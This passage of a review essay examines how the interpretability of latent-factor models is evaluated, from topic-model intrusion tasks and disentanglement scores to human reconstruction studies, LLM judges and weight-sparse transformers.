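| *New York Times* | 100 | −7.276 / 778 | −7.265 / 762 | −7.283 / 785 |
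| *New York Times* | 150 | −7.248 / 777 | −7.247 / 756 | −7.238 / 770 |
| Wikipedia | 50 | −7.526 / 962 | −7.533 / 937 | −7.538 / 976 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | −7.463 / 936 | −7.439 / 880 | −7.475 / 952 |
| Wikipedia | 150 | −7.427 / 930 | −7.387 / 852 | −7.436 / 945 |

CTM has the best rank in five of the six rows but the best likelihood in only three. Its largest likelihood lead over LDA is 0.039 nats per word, on Wikipedia with 150 topics. The Wikipedia articles had about 300 words each after filtering, so this is about 12 nats per article. On the *New York Times*, its lead with 150 topics is only 0.001 nats per word.

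Chang and colleagues estimated a test document's topic shares from the document itself and then scored its words using those shares, so these scores aren't quite held-out likelihoods. Like a reconstruction score, they include no penalty for shares that are improbable under the prior. The three models restrict the shares differently, so this omission may favour some of them.

To test the topics, Chang and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each job contained ten tasks and went to eight workers. In the **word intrusion** task, a worker saw the five most probable words of a topic, shuffled together with an intruder, and had to pick the word that didn't belong. The intruder had a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another, so that workers couldn't spot it just because it was rare. A topic's score, called model precision,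 is the share of workers who found the intruder:

MP = (1/S) Σ 1(worker s picked the true intruder)

S is the number of workers. Random guessing would give an average precision of 1/6, or about 0.17. One LDA topic contained "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting", and workers found its intruder easily. Another contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic, so the precision was at most 0.125.

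The **topic intrusion** task tests whether the model assigns suitable topics to a document. Workers read a title and the first few sentences, then saw four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three were the document's largest topics, and the fourth was an intruder with a small share. The score, called topic log odds, compares the share of the true intruder, j*, with the share of the topic that each worker chose, jₛ:

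TLO = (1/S) Σ ( log θ_j* − log θ_jₛ )

The best possible score is 0. Suppose the intruder's share is 0.01, six of eight workers find it, and the other two pick a topic with a share of 0.20. Each mistake contributes log(0.01/0.20), or −3.0, so the average is −0.75. If the intruder's share had been 0.001, the same answers would have scored −1.32. A model that gives its least relevant topics very small shares therefore gets a worse score for the same human choices, so these scores are harder to compare between models than word intrusion scores.

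Documents on a narrow subject had high topic log odds. The Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored high, while the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce, scored near the bottom.

LDA had the best precision on word intrusion in most cases, and CTM did worst overall. LDA and pLSI also generally beat CTM on topic intrusion. People therefore agreed least with CTM's topics and assignments, even though CTM usually had the best held-out likelihood. Average precision on word intrusion was roughly 0.65 to 0.80, well above guessing, so people could make sense of most topics from all three models.

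### How far three topic models support a trade-off

Chang and colleagues write that models are "often trading improved likelihood for lower interpretability". Their data clearly show that better likelihood doesn't guarantee more understandable topics, but they are much weaker evidence that improving one generally worsens the other.

The 18 fitted models come from only three closely related designs, so one unusual design can create or remove an overall trend. Much of the proposed trade-off depends on CTM. Between the other two designs, the better predictor is usually also the more interpretable one. LDA has a better likelihood than pLSI in five of the six rows, and it did best in most of the human evaluations.

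Going from 50 to 150 topics improved the likelihood of every design on both collections, while precision on word intrusion tended to fall. Chang and colleagues suggest that finer topics are less useful to people. This trade-off is plausible, but it concerns the number of factors, and the trend line for each design and collection is based on three points. On topic intrusion, the scores of LDA and pLSI hardly changed with the number of topics.

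The test may also have been harder for CTM. If CTM has learned that two topics often occur together, an intruder drawn from one may seem to fit in the other. For example, a worker who sees "senate" among words about taxation could reasonably not pick it, because the words are related. Chang and colleagues raise this possibility. Choosing intruders only from topics that rarely occur with the one being tested would help to check it.

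Topics whose top words have many dictionary senses also tended to have lower precision (correlation −0.235), so some low scores may reflect ambiguous words more than incoherent topics.

Other work supports the narrower conclusion that likelihood is not enough to judge interpretability. *SimLDA* (2022) cites an experiment by Minka and Lafferty on simulated documents, where the true topics are known. Two models had almost the same perplexity (e raised to the negative log-likelihood per word) but differed greatly in how well they recovered the topics. *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024) reports that researchers now use perplexity less often, partly because it often contradicts human judgement and partly because different topic models compute it differently.

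Tests with people are still uncommon, and *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) cites the cost of paying judges as a main obstacle. It also adds topic word mixing, a task that tests whether people can tell two topics apart. Word intrusion can't detect duplicates, since three copies of the same clear topic would all score well. The three trunk factors in the oi-VAE raise the same concern about duplication.

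### Using fit as a threshold

If many models fit about equally well, one can first discard those that fit badly and then let people choose among the rest. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, built a procedure of this kind for classifiers. They looked for the model M that maximizes

p(X|M) p(M)

where p(X|M) measures how well the model fits the data X, and the prior p(M) measures how easily people can use the model.

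Unlike an ordinary likelihood, their p(X|M) stays at its maximum as long as the classifier's accuracy is above a threshold, and is lower when accuracy is below that threshold. On census records, where the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the threshold was 80% and the best decision trees reached 83%. A tree with 81% accuracy therefore had the same p(X|M) as one with 83%.

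The prior came from timing how long users took to work out what a decision tree would predict, given the tree and the details of one example. The tree's score was a fixed maximum time minus the users' average response time, so faster answers meant a higher score.

Training a tree takes little computation, but every value of p(M) needs a user study. Lage and colleagues therefore trained 500 trees for each of three datasets, with varied settings, and used a statistical model to predict the response times of trees that nobody had tested. At each step they tested the tree with the lowest value of

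predicted time − uncertainty

Suppose tree A has a predicted time of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and tree B has 22 seconds with an uncertainty of 6. Subtracting the uncertainty gives 18 for A and 16 for B, so B is next. B is predicted to be slower on average, but it has a better chance of being very fast.

They ran ten rounds with machine learning researchers as the users, on the census data and on a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms. Response times fell over the rounds on both datasets. Practice probably explains only a small part of the drop, because a user who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster. An earlier trial on Mechanical Turk had failed because the workers' times varied too much.

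The search procedure settled on trees with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom data, but on trees that used the fewest features for the census data. In simulations, the best model by one of these measures often ranked far down by another. A researcher who equates interpretability with a single kind of sparsity could therefore choose a model that users find harder to interpret than an equally accurate alternative.

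The thresholds were lenient. Some trees classified every mushroom in the validation data correctly, but the cutoff was 95%, which is too low for deciding which mushrooms are safe to eat. Lage and colleagues also had no separate test set, so we don't know how well the chosen trees would predict new data. Response time favors trees that people can trace quickly, even if they learn little about mushrooms from doing so.

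This approach suits generative models well, although Lage and colleagues didn't apply it to them. A researcher could train many sparse and dense VAEs, keep those whose held-out log-likelihood is within a non-inferiority margin of the best, and ask people to predict what each factor does. Models with the original and rotated versions of the stride and crouch factors would both pass the likelihood threshold, but the human test would distinguish them. The selected model would then need to be evaluated on new test data with new judges.

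### Recommendation models

Recommender systems allow a comparison across more designs. They represent each user by a list of latent factors and use it to suggest items. In *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) trained five such models on four datasets: music CDs sold on Amazon, films from MovieLens, businesses on Yelp and children's books on GoodReads. They tuned all the models for recommendation quality and trained each with five random seeds.

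Nobody knows the true factors behind people's tastes, so the researchers made substitutes for them. For three of the datasets, they grouped the 100 most common tags into 20 clusters and assigned a user to a cluster if at least half of the user's items belonged to it. For the books, they used readers' bookshelf labels. They then trained a classifier for each cluster or shelf to predict from the latent factors whether a user belonged to it.

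Their disentanglement score for a latent factor is 1 minus the entropy of its importance across these classifiers. With 20 clusters, the score is 1 for a factor that matters for only one cluster, 0.77 for a factor that matters equally for two, and 0 for a factor that matters equally for all 20. The model's overall score is a weighted average of its factors' scores.

To measure interpretability, Dervishaj and colleagues used LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction. They applied both to the same classifiers and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the pattern of important factors differed between classifiers. The scores, LIME-global and SHAP-global, run from 0 to 1 and are high when different clusters depend on different factors.

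Disentanglement and interpretability were correlated, with coefficients from 0.51 to 0.95, but the two measures overlap by design. With two clusters and two latent factors, for example, both measures equal 1 if each classifier uses its own factor and 0 if both classifiers use both factors equally. A high correlation was therefore likely whether or not people would have found the factors interpretable, and the study had no human participants.

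Disentanglement was less consistently related to recommendation quality. The relation was statistically significant when the analysis accounted for differences between models, but not when it accounted for differences between datasets. Two of the models, PureSVD, a simple linear method, and MacridVAE, a VAE designed to separate users' intentions, illustrate this. Recall@10 measures how well the top ten suggestions recover a user's held-out items, and higher is better in every column.

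| Dataset | Recall@10: PureSVD | MacridVAE | Disentanglement: PureSVD | MacridVAE | SHAP-global: PureSVD | MacridVAE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon CDs | 0.039 | 0.182 | 0.264 | 0.202 | 0.595 | 0.627 |
| MovieLens | 0.367 | 0.381 | 0.157 | 0.121 | 0.439 | 0.431 |
| Yelp | 0.039 | 0.083 | 0.299 | 0.221 | 0.660 | 0.557 |
| GoodReads | 0.250 | 0.408 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.438 | 0.561 |

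MacridVAE recommends better on all four datasets, but it is more disentangled on only one and has the higher SHAP-global score on two. Recall isn't likelihood, so these results are only indirect evidence about whether models with a better generative fit have better factors.

The disentanglement scores also depend heavily on how researchers construct the factors. An earlier study reported 0.745 for a β-VAE on MovieLens, but Dervishaj and colleagues got 0.188 when they tried to follow the same definitions. Clusters of tastes overlap as well, since people who like one kind of film often like another. *Rethinking Disentanglement Under Dependent Factors of Variation* points out that existing measures often assume independent factors, which real data rarely have.

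The β-VAE and MultiVAE, an ordinary VAE for recommendations, provide the comparison closest to a controlled test because they differ mainly in their KL weight. On all four datasets, the β-VAE had lower recall and lower disentanglement, LIME-global and SHAP-global scores. On Amazon CDs, for example, recall fell from 0.109 to 0.076 and disentanglement from 0.214 to 0.130. The heavier KL penalty made the recommendations worse and, by the study's measures, did not make the factors more interpretable.

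## What evidence shows that a factor is interpretable, beyond looking at it?

The recommendation study scored interpretability without asking anyone to interpret a factor. In papers on sparse VAEs, by contrast, researchers usually look at some factors, recognize a few and call the model interpretable. They can be right, but this kind of inspection offers few ways to find out that a model isn't interpretable.

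### How inspection misleads

The simplest problem is that a paper may show only its clearest factors. A reader who sees three clear factors from a model with 30 can't tell whether the other 27 are just as clear. Even when a paper shows every factor, some may look meaningful by chance. If each of 20 meaningless factors had a 10% chance of resembling some known brain network, at least two of them would do so 61% of the time. The two networks that Ainsworth and colleagues recognized in their brain recordings are therefore weak evidence on their own.

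Researchers also name factors after seeing the results. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, fitted a VAE to statistics from the 2018 football World Cup. One factor affected fouls, red cards, free kicks and ball possession, and they interpreted it as game control. The name is reasonable, but it would have fitted almost as well if the factor had affected passes and corners instead of red cards and fouls, so it is weak evidence that this particular combination means something.

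A sparse display also looks simple whatever it contains. Suppose a body has 30 joints in five regions of six, and a program lists three random joints for each factor. At least two joints share a region in 47% of the lists, so a generous reader could call many of them arm or leg factors. All three share a region in only 2.5%. By this rough standard, chance would produce fewer than one such factor out of 16 on average, while the oi-VAE has nine. This supports the claim that its factors follow anatomy, but it doesn't show that sparsity is responsible, since nobody made the same lists for the dense VAE.

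In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that the field relies too heavily on intuition and that this has sometimes led to illusory progress. Their case studies concern single neurons and saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that influence a network's output, but the criticism applies to latent factors too. "Factor 3 controls the left arm" is testable only if someone says what would count against it, such as the right leg moving when factor 3 changes.

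They still want researchers to look at examples, and recommend using intuition as a starting point for clear hypotheses that a test could disprove. Inspection is useful for this because nobody would think of testing whether a factor represents an attention network without first seeing which brain regions it affects. It is also a quick way to find obvious failures. But it is a mistake to treat a hypothesis formed this way as a result before testing it.

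### Changing one factor at a time

With images, inspection usually means a latent traversal. The researcher encodes one example, changes a single factor in steps while holding the others fixed, and looks at the decoded images. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* relies partly on traversals. Its method, Aux-VAE, learns from simulated galaxy images and some of their underlying physical quantities. In the case shown, the method tied three of the ten factors to the galaxy's radius and two measures of how gravity distorts its shape.

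The paper shows traversals of the six factors with the largest effects, for Aux-VAE and two competing VAEs. Including the competitors makes this inspection more informative than most. Changing Aux-VAE's three tied factors altered the radius and distortion as intended, while changing the others had no noticeable effect. But the paper's scatterplots suggest that the other factors jointly carried information about brightness. If seven factors contribute equally to brightness, moving one of them by one standard deviation changes brightness by only 0.38 standard deviations, which is easy to miss in a row of small images.

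IDVAE, one of the competitors, also looked better in the traversals than in its score. In the traversals, three of its factors matched the radius and the two distortions well. On a score based on correlations with the known quantities, it reached 0.73, compared with 0.94 for Aux-VAE. However, this score favors Aux-VAE, because its training directly rewards very similar correlations.

The result of a traversal also depends on where it starts. In a model of waves with separate factors for height and frequency, changing the frequency does nothing to a wave of zero height. Someone who started from a flat line would conclude that the model had no factor for frequency.

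### Scores against known factors

If researchers know the true factors behind each example, they can measure how closely the learned factors match them. Two common scores are the DCI disentanglement score and the mutual information gap (MIG).

For DCI, a program learns to predict each true factor from the learned ones and records how important each learned factor was. Let P_ik be the share of learned factor i's importance that goes to predicting true factor k, and let K be the number of true factors. The score for learned factor i is

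D_i = 1 + Σ P_ik log_K P_ik

The overall score is a weighted average of the learned factors' scores, as in the study by Dervishaj and colleagues, which used the same entropy formula. With two true factors, a learned factor with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.53.

MIG starts from the true factors instead. For each true factor v_k, it finds the two learned factors that carry the most information about it and divides the difference by the entropy H(v_k):

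MIG = (1/K) Σ [ I(z_best; v_k) − I(z_second; v_k) ] / H(v_k)

If objects are equally often small or large, their size has an entropy of 0.69 nats. When the best learned factor carries 0.60 nats of information about size and the second best carries 0.20, the gap for size is the difference divided by the entropy, (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.69 = 0.58.

The two scores penalize different faults. Suppose each image contains an object that is small or large and on the left or right, with all four combinations equally common. Four models could represent this as follows:

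| What the learned factors represent | DCI | MIG |
|---|---:|---:|
| Size; position | 1 | 1 |
| Size; size again; position | 1 | 0.5 |
| One factor with four levels, one for each combination | 0 | 1 |
| Size plus position; size minus position | 0 | 0 |

DCI doesn't penalize duplicate factors, and MIG doesn't penalize a factor that combines several properties. Both correctly give a score of zero when a model learns the sum and difference of two properties instead of a separate factor for each, even though likelihood can't distinguish the two cases.

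Both formulas need the true size and position for every image used in the test. These values are known when a program drew the images, but nobody has a list of the true factors behind a person's walk. The formulas also can't test factors that nobody thought to label.

Lang and colleagues propose a score that needs no labels. They vary each learned factor for many examples and record how much each observed variable changes. Two factors are well separated if they change different variables. If two factors change three variables by (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 5), the differences add up to 9 and the changes to 11, so the separation is 9/11, or 0.82. The full index combines all pairs of factors and is lower if the factors leave many variables unaffected or if one factor dominates.

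The paper reports that the index rises consistently with two established scores, but its results on the smaller artificial dataset don't show this. There, the model with the third-highest index of six (0.633) has the lowest value on one of the established scores (0.84). The agreement is closer on the larger dataset. More fundamentally, the index measures whether factors affect different variables. A sparse decoder can achieve that with groups of variables that mean nothing to anyone, so the index can't replace a test with people.

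### Asking people to reproduce a target

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test of whether people understand a model's factors. A participant sees two examples generated by the same model and tries to make the first match the second using sliders, one for each factor. Moving a slider immediately changes the first example. People can sometimes succeed by trial and error, but someone who understands the factors should know which slider to move and in which direction.

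Ross and colleagues used three datasets: dSprites, handwritten digits, and Sinelines, a set of artificial curves made by adding a straight line to a wave. For dSprites and Sinelines, they could build a model from the true factors and compare it with a VAE and an ordinary autoencoder, which has no prior over its factors. The digits have no known factors, so they compared five learned models instead, including a β-TCVAE, which is a VAE trained to make its factors independent, and a version of it that also learned from digit labels.

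Ninety people recruited on Mechanical Turk did the dSprites and Sinelines tests, with 15 for each combination of dataset and task. Each person worked with all three models. Another 105 people did the digit tests, which included two models with ten factors, and each of them worked with one model. A match required 90% agreement for dSprites and Sinelines and 75% for digits. Participants could skip a question after trying for 30 seconds, or 45 for digits.

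The table gives the results for models with five factors. The reconstruction error is for examples outside the training data, and lower is better.

| Dataset | Model | DCI | MIG | Reconstruction error | Targets reached |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 6.5 | 15% |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 8.1 | 51% |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.9 | 75% |
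| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 34% |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 63% |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 83% |
| Digits | Autoencoder | – | – | 15.5 | 38% |
| Digits | VAE | – | – | 16.2 | 40% |
| Digits | InfoGAN | – | – | – | 51% |
| Digits | β-TCVAE | – | – | 25.4 | 62% |
| Digits | β-TCVAE with labels | – | – | 20.8 | 73% |

On dSprites and Sinelines, people did best with the true factors and worst with the autoencoder. The differences between the two were significant even after a strict correction for the paper's 435 statistical tests. These results are good evidence that the test detects large differences in interpretability, and they support using DCI and MIG where labels exist.

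The digit results are less certain. People reached 22 percentage points more targets with the β-TCVAE than with the ordinary VAE, but the reported spread implies a 95% interval from about 1 to 43 points. The β-TCVAE's reconstruction error was also 57% higher. This is one of the few experiments that measure both human understanding and fit, though it measures fit by reconstruction error rather than likelihood. It doesn't support the claim that a model can be made interpretable without fitting worse.

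A model with poor reconstructions might make the task easier even if its factors are not interpretable. The targets come from the model itself, so if it can generate only a narrow range of images, a random setting of the sliders is more likely to match. If the decoder ignores its factors entirely, it always produces the same image, so every participant reaches every target immediately. Ross and colleagues doubt that this explains their results. The β-TCVAE with labels reconstructs digits better than the one without, but people still reached more targets with it. On Sinelines, the model with the true factors has no reconstruction error and was the easiest to use.

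The study's exclusion rule probably made the differences between models look smaller. For the digits, it left out anyone who reached no targets. With ten factors, 42% of participants remained for the autoencoder and 88% for the β-TCVAE with labels. Counting everyone excluded as having reached no targets would lower the average from 35% to about 15% for the autoencoder and from 71% to about 62% for the β-TCVAE.

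They also tested the more familiar approach of showing people static pictures. Participants saw traversals or typical examples for one factor, then judged whether its value was low, medium or high in a new example. The results did not clearly separate the models. On Sinelines, participants who saw typical examples answered 81% of the questions correctly for the autoencoder but only 65% for the true factors.

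Interviews suggest that participants matched pictures by appearance without working out what the factor did. This was easy with the autoencoder because its typical examples were often so alike. Some true factors were hard to judge for reasons unrelated to understanding, since a shape rotated by almost a full turn looks the same as one that hasn't rotated. In many papers, readers have to judge models from these same kinds of pictures.

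In a smaller study, ten students thought aloud while working with the digit models and typed in names for the sliders. For one factor of the five-factor β-TCVAE with labels, they wrote "ccw", "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate" and "skew rotate cw/ccw", which all describe tilting the digit. For one of the unlabelled model's factors, the names included "thickness", "closedness" and "2-0". Similar names chosen independently by several people are much better evidence that a factor is interpretable than a single name chosen by the model's authors.

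Ross and colleagues note that a model with 100 factors may overwhelm anyone unless only a few matter at a time. A sparse decoder, which they did not test, could help. For example, someone who wanted to bend the left knee in a pose generated by an oi-VAE would only need the sliders linked to that knee.

### Automated coherence against human judgement

Human tests take time and money, so topic modellers often use an automated score called coherence. The usual version, normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), measures how often a topic's top words occur near each other in a large collection of text. For words a and b, it is

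log[ P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b)) ] / −log P(a,b)

If two words each appear in 1% of ten-word stretches and appear together in 0.5%, their NPMI is 0.74. It would be 0 if they appeared together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always appeared together. Researchers adopted NPMI because it had agreed reasonably well with human judgements of older topic models.

Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, examined 40 papers on topic models that use neural networks. All 40 claimed better coherence, but none systematically asked people about the topics. Only five tuned every model compared.

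Hoyle and colleagues then compared three models: a standard implementation of LDA, a VAE with a Dirichlet prior (D-VAE), and a model that uses word embeddings. They tried 164 settings of each model on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles and chose the setting with the highest NPMI. At least 15 people judged each topic in each of two tasks, rating how related its words were and finding an intruder. They calculated that they needed this many judges for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. By the same calculation, the eight workers per topic in the study by Chang and colleagues were too few.

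D-VAE won clearly on NPMI, with LDA second. In the human evaluations, D-VAE did better when people looked for intruders, but LDA did better when they rated the topics. The average ratings were all between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3.

Hoyle and colleagues measured how often automated scores mislead by repeatedly drawing two sets of 50 topics and treating them as rival models. When NPMI showed a significant difference between the sets, people's judgements showed no corresponding difference in 31% to 48% of cases, depending on the task and texts. The best alternative score still made this error about a fifth of the time.

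One reason is that NPMI favours specialized topics. People said they knew the words in over 90% of judgements for LDA, but only 70% for D-VAE. A D-VAE topic with "inc", "6mo", "earns" and "otc" had an NPMI of 0.56 because these terms occur together in financial listings, but people gave it an average rating of only 1.60. A topic with "city", "mayor" and "governor" had an NPMI of only 0.09, yet everyone found its intruder.

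The human tests also missed sensible topics. Only 23% of people found the intruder in a topic that contained "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker". Those words come from property listings, which were common in the newspaper, and someone who knew the collection would probably have recognized the topic. Hoyle and colleagues conclude that both kinds of evaluation need rethinking, and that the people who judge a model should resemble those who will use it.

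### Language models as judges

Researchers have since tried using language models in place of human judges. *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) cites studies in which language models imitated human judgements of coherence and intruding words. In *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), a language model compares the topics that two topic models assigned to a document and chooses the better description. A statistical model then ranks the topic models from many such choices. The paper reports strong agreement with human rankings on two datasets, one from Wikipedia and one of poems.

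Results in neighbouring areas are more mixed. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) compared how people and language models judged whether themes matched a set of texts. The models agreed with each other more than with the human raters, and they sometimes overlooked small mismatches that people noticed. Asking several language models is therefore not equivalent to asking several people, because the models may make the same mistakes.

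*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.60 between human and automated scores across five models (p = 0.28). A correlation of that size would be useful if it were real, but with only five models, chance could easily have produced it. The automated total left out two measures because they were negatively related to every human criterion. Dropping measures after seeing that they disagree with human scores tends to exaggerate the agreement.

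A language model trained on medical papers may have more information about gene groups than a paid online worker, so automated judges could still be useful for screening thousands of factors. Before trusting them on a particular kind of data, researchers need to compare their judgments with those of qualified people on a sample of the factors.

### Do the same factors appear again?

Agreement among judges doesn't help if the next training run produces different factors. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a falsifiable claim about a fault inside a model requires a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention, and clear criteria for success or failure. The same requirements apply to claims about latent factors. If factor 6 represents an attention network in one run and nothing recognizable in nine others, the result may be due to the random starting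 weights.

Checking this takes some care because the numbering of factors is arbitrary. The first factor in one run may correspond to the third in another. Lang and colleagues handle this as follows, usually with ten training runs:

1. They separate the factors in each run into informative and uninformative ones, using the size of each factor's KL term.
2. They take the run with the most informative factors as the reference.
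3. They correlate each informative factor's effects on the observed variables with those of every informative factor in the reference run.
4. They match the pair with the highest correlation, remove it, and repeat until no correlation exceeds a threshold.

They then match the leftover factors at random and average the results over all the runs.

Taking the best pair first doesn't always give the best overall matching. Suppose factor A in one run has a correlation of 0.90 with factor C and 0.80 with factor D in another run, while factor B in the first run has a correlation of 0.85 with C and 0.10 with D. The procedure matches A with C, which leaves B with D at 0.10. Matching A with D and B with C would give correlations of 0.80 and 0.85. Lang and colleagues mention a standard algorithm that finds the best overall matching, but they leave the comparison to later work.

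Lang and colleagues designed the procedure to combine runs. The greater concern is that an averaged heatmap can look tidy even if some factors appeared in only a few of those runs. Randomly matching the leftover factors also mixes unrelated ones. The number of runs with a good match for each factor would be better evidence of stability.

A high correlation also needs to be compared with chance, because the procedure searches for the highest one. Five informative factors in each run give 25 correlations to choose from, each computed across the 12 observed variables. If the factors were unrelated, the largest correlation would typically be nearly 0.6. One could estimate this baseline for a real dataset by shuffling the variables before matching.

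Stability doesn't prove interpretability either. Principal component analysis returns the same components on every run, apart from their signs, whether or not anyone can understand them. A factor could also be stable across random seeds but depend on the people in the recordings, so researchers should repeat the training with recordings of different people.

### Predicting a change before seeing it

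People should be able to predict what happens when someone changes a stable, named factor. This is half of Whitney's criterion for understanding a representation. Researchers can test it with little more than the material they already use for traversals, provided they write down the prediction first.

One group of people could name each factor from training examples. A second group, given only the name and a new pose, would choose which of four altered poses results from raising that factor. With 20 factors, guessing gives five correct answers on average, and nine or more only about 4% of the time. The test should include every factor or a random sample, and the dense baseline's factors should go through the same procedure.

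The wrong options in a prediction test need to be plausible. In an oi-VAE, a factor without a link to the head can't move it, so anyone who reads the weights can predict that the head will stay still. Asking whether the leg will bend or swing forward would be more informative, because the list of linked joints isn't enough to tell. The researchers should also agree beforehand on the consequence of a failed prediction, such as counting the factor as uninterpretable.

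Ross and colleagues found some evidence that people make such predictions when they understand a model. Participants who understood the sliders often knew which one to move and in which direction, while those who didn't moved each slider in turn and watched the agreement score. Participants also improved most consistently from one question to the next with the more interpretable models.

Correct predictions show that people understand how the model generates data, but not that the factor exists in the world. A model might have a clear factor that swings the left arm and right leg together, even though separate processes in the body produce the two movements.

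### How much a small user study can show

Ross and colleagues needed only 15 participants per condition to distinguish the true factors from an autoencoder because the difference was very large and each person tried both models. Two reasonable methods usually differ by less.

In *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with just over 20 participants each. Their method, CEDAR, works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that vision-language models use to represent images. It looks for a rotation after which a few coordinates are enough to reconstruct each embedding approximately. The resulting code is sparse but has no more coordinates than the original embedding. For some models, CEDAR then names each coordinate after the word whose embedding points in the most similar direction.

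They compared CEDAR with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a sparse code, usually with many more coordinates:

- **Preference.** 23 people saw eight images, each with two lists of five concepts, and generally preferred CEDAR's list.
- **Relevance.** 22 people saw eight images, each with three concepts from each method, and more often selected CEDAR's concepts as relevant.
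- **Descriptions.** 21 people rated captions for ten images on a scale from 1 to 3. The captions came from the full embedding, from CEDAR's sparse version, and from a sparse version without the rotation. CEDAR's ratings were close to those for the full embedding and much better than those without the rotation.

Kubaty and colleagues sensibly randomized the order of the methods, but they report no significance tests or confidence intervals, and the studies are small enough for this to matter. Suppose 70% of all people would prefer CEDAR overall. With 23 participants, a simple two-sided test would be significant at the 5% level only if at least 17 preferred it, which would happen in only 44% of such studies. That 44% is the study's power, or its chance of detecting a real effect, and researchers commonly aim for at least 80%.

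More participants wouldn't make up for having only eight images. Twenty people who look at the same eight images give a fairly precise answer about those images, but much less information about new ones. If CEDAR gave better lists for 80% of all images, it would win on all eight only 17% of the time, and a win on seven of eight wouldn't be significant in a simple test that treats each image as one observation.

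The comparison with the full embedding needs even more data, because Kubaty and colleagues want to show that CEDAR's captions are about as good. Suppose the average ratings were identical and the difference varied between images with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With ten images, the one-sided 95% limit would still allow a loss of 0.29 points, the same average loss as if 29 of every 100 captions dropped by a full grade.

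The studies also asked participants only to judge whether words and captions suited an image, which doesn't show that they understood the coordinates. Participants never changed a coordinate or predicted its effect. A good image-tagging program could do well on the same questions without revealing anything about the embedding. Kubaty and colleagues caution that the concept names come from similarity to text and are not guaranteed or causal explanations of what the model does.

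## What happens when the tests are applied to sparse language models?

CEDAR and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) both describe the activations of a model that has already been trained. Researchers often fit SAEs to language models, but they can also train a language model to be sparse from the start. Only the second approach produces an alternative to a dense language model, because an SAE can't generate text on its own.

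A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum over its tokens:

log p(text) = Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

A sparse language model has no latent factors to average over, so this sum is exact and loose bounds are not a problem. Researchers usually report the loss, which is the negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better.

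### Training a transformer with most weights at zero

A transformer, the usual network for language models, represents each token as a list of numbers called channels. Each layer reads from the channels and adds its results back to them. In an ordinary transformer almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to every channel. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers in which each neuron has only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). These models are the closest language-model equivalent of a sparse decoder.

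After each ordinary training step, Gao and colleagues' algorithm keeps the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. With a limit of two nonzero weights, a matrix with the weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 would keep 0.9 and −0.5 unchanged, whereas a group lasso would shrink them. Training starts with a dense model, and the algorithm lowers the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training. The sparsest models have about one nonzero weight in a thousand.

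The models learned to predict Python code that other language models had written. To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They then looked for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could do each task:

1. They treated every neuron, attention channel, and read from or write to a channel as a node. Each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge.
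2. They deleted a node by fixing its activation at its average over the training text.
3. They trained a set of on-off switches, one per node, to keep the circuit small while holding the loss on the task at 0.15. This corresponds to giving the right answer a typical probability of about 86%.
4. They counted the remaining edges and took the geometric mean over the 20 tasks, so that one very large circuit couldn't dominate the result.

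They retuned the search for every combination of model and task, with 256 pruning runs each time. The dense models therefore got the same tuning as the sparse ones, unlike in many of the VAE comparisons.

The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's at about the same loss on the training distribution. When Gao and colleagues deleted only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the task fell sharply, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

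Some of the 16-fold difference comes from how edges are counted. Suppose a circuit has ten neurons that read from ten channels. In a dense model, this gives 100 edges, however weak some of them are. In a sparse model with the same 20 nodes, there may be only 15. The search deletes only whole nodes, so it can't remove the dense model's weak edges individually. Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be ideal. That would probably shrink the dense circuits more than the sparse ones.

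### The cost in loss and in computation

When Gao and colleagues held the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but a worse loss. Longer training improved the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

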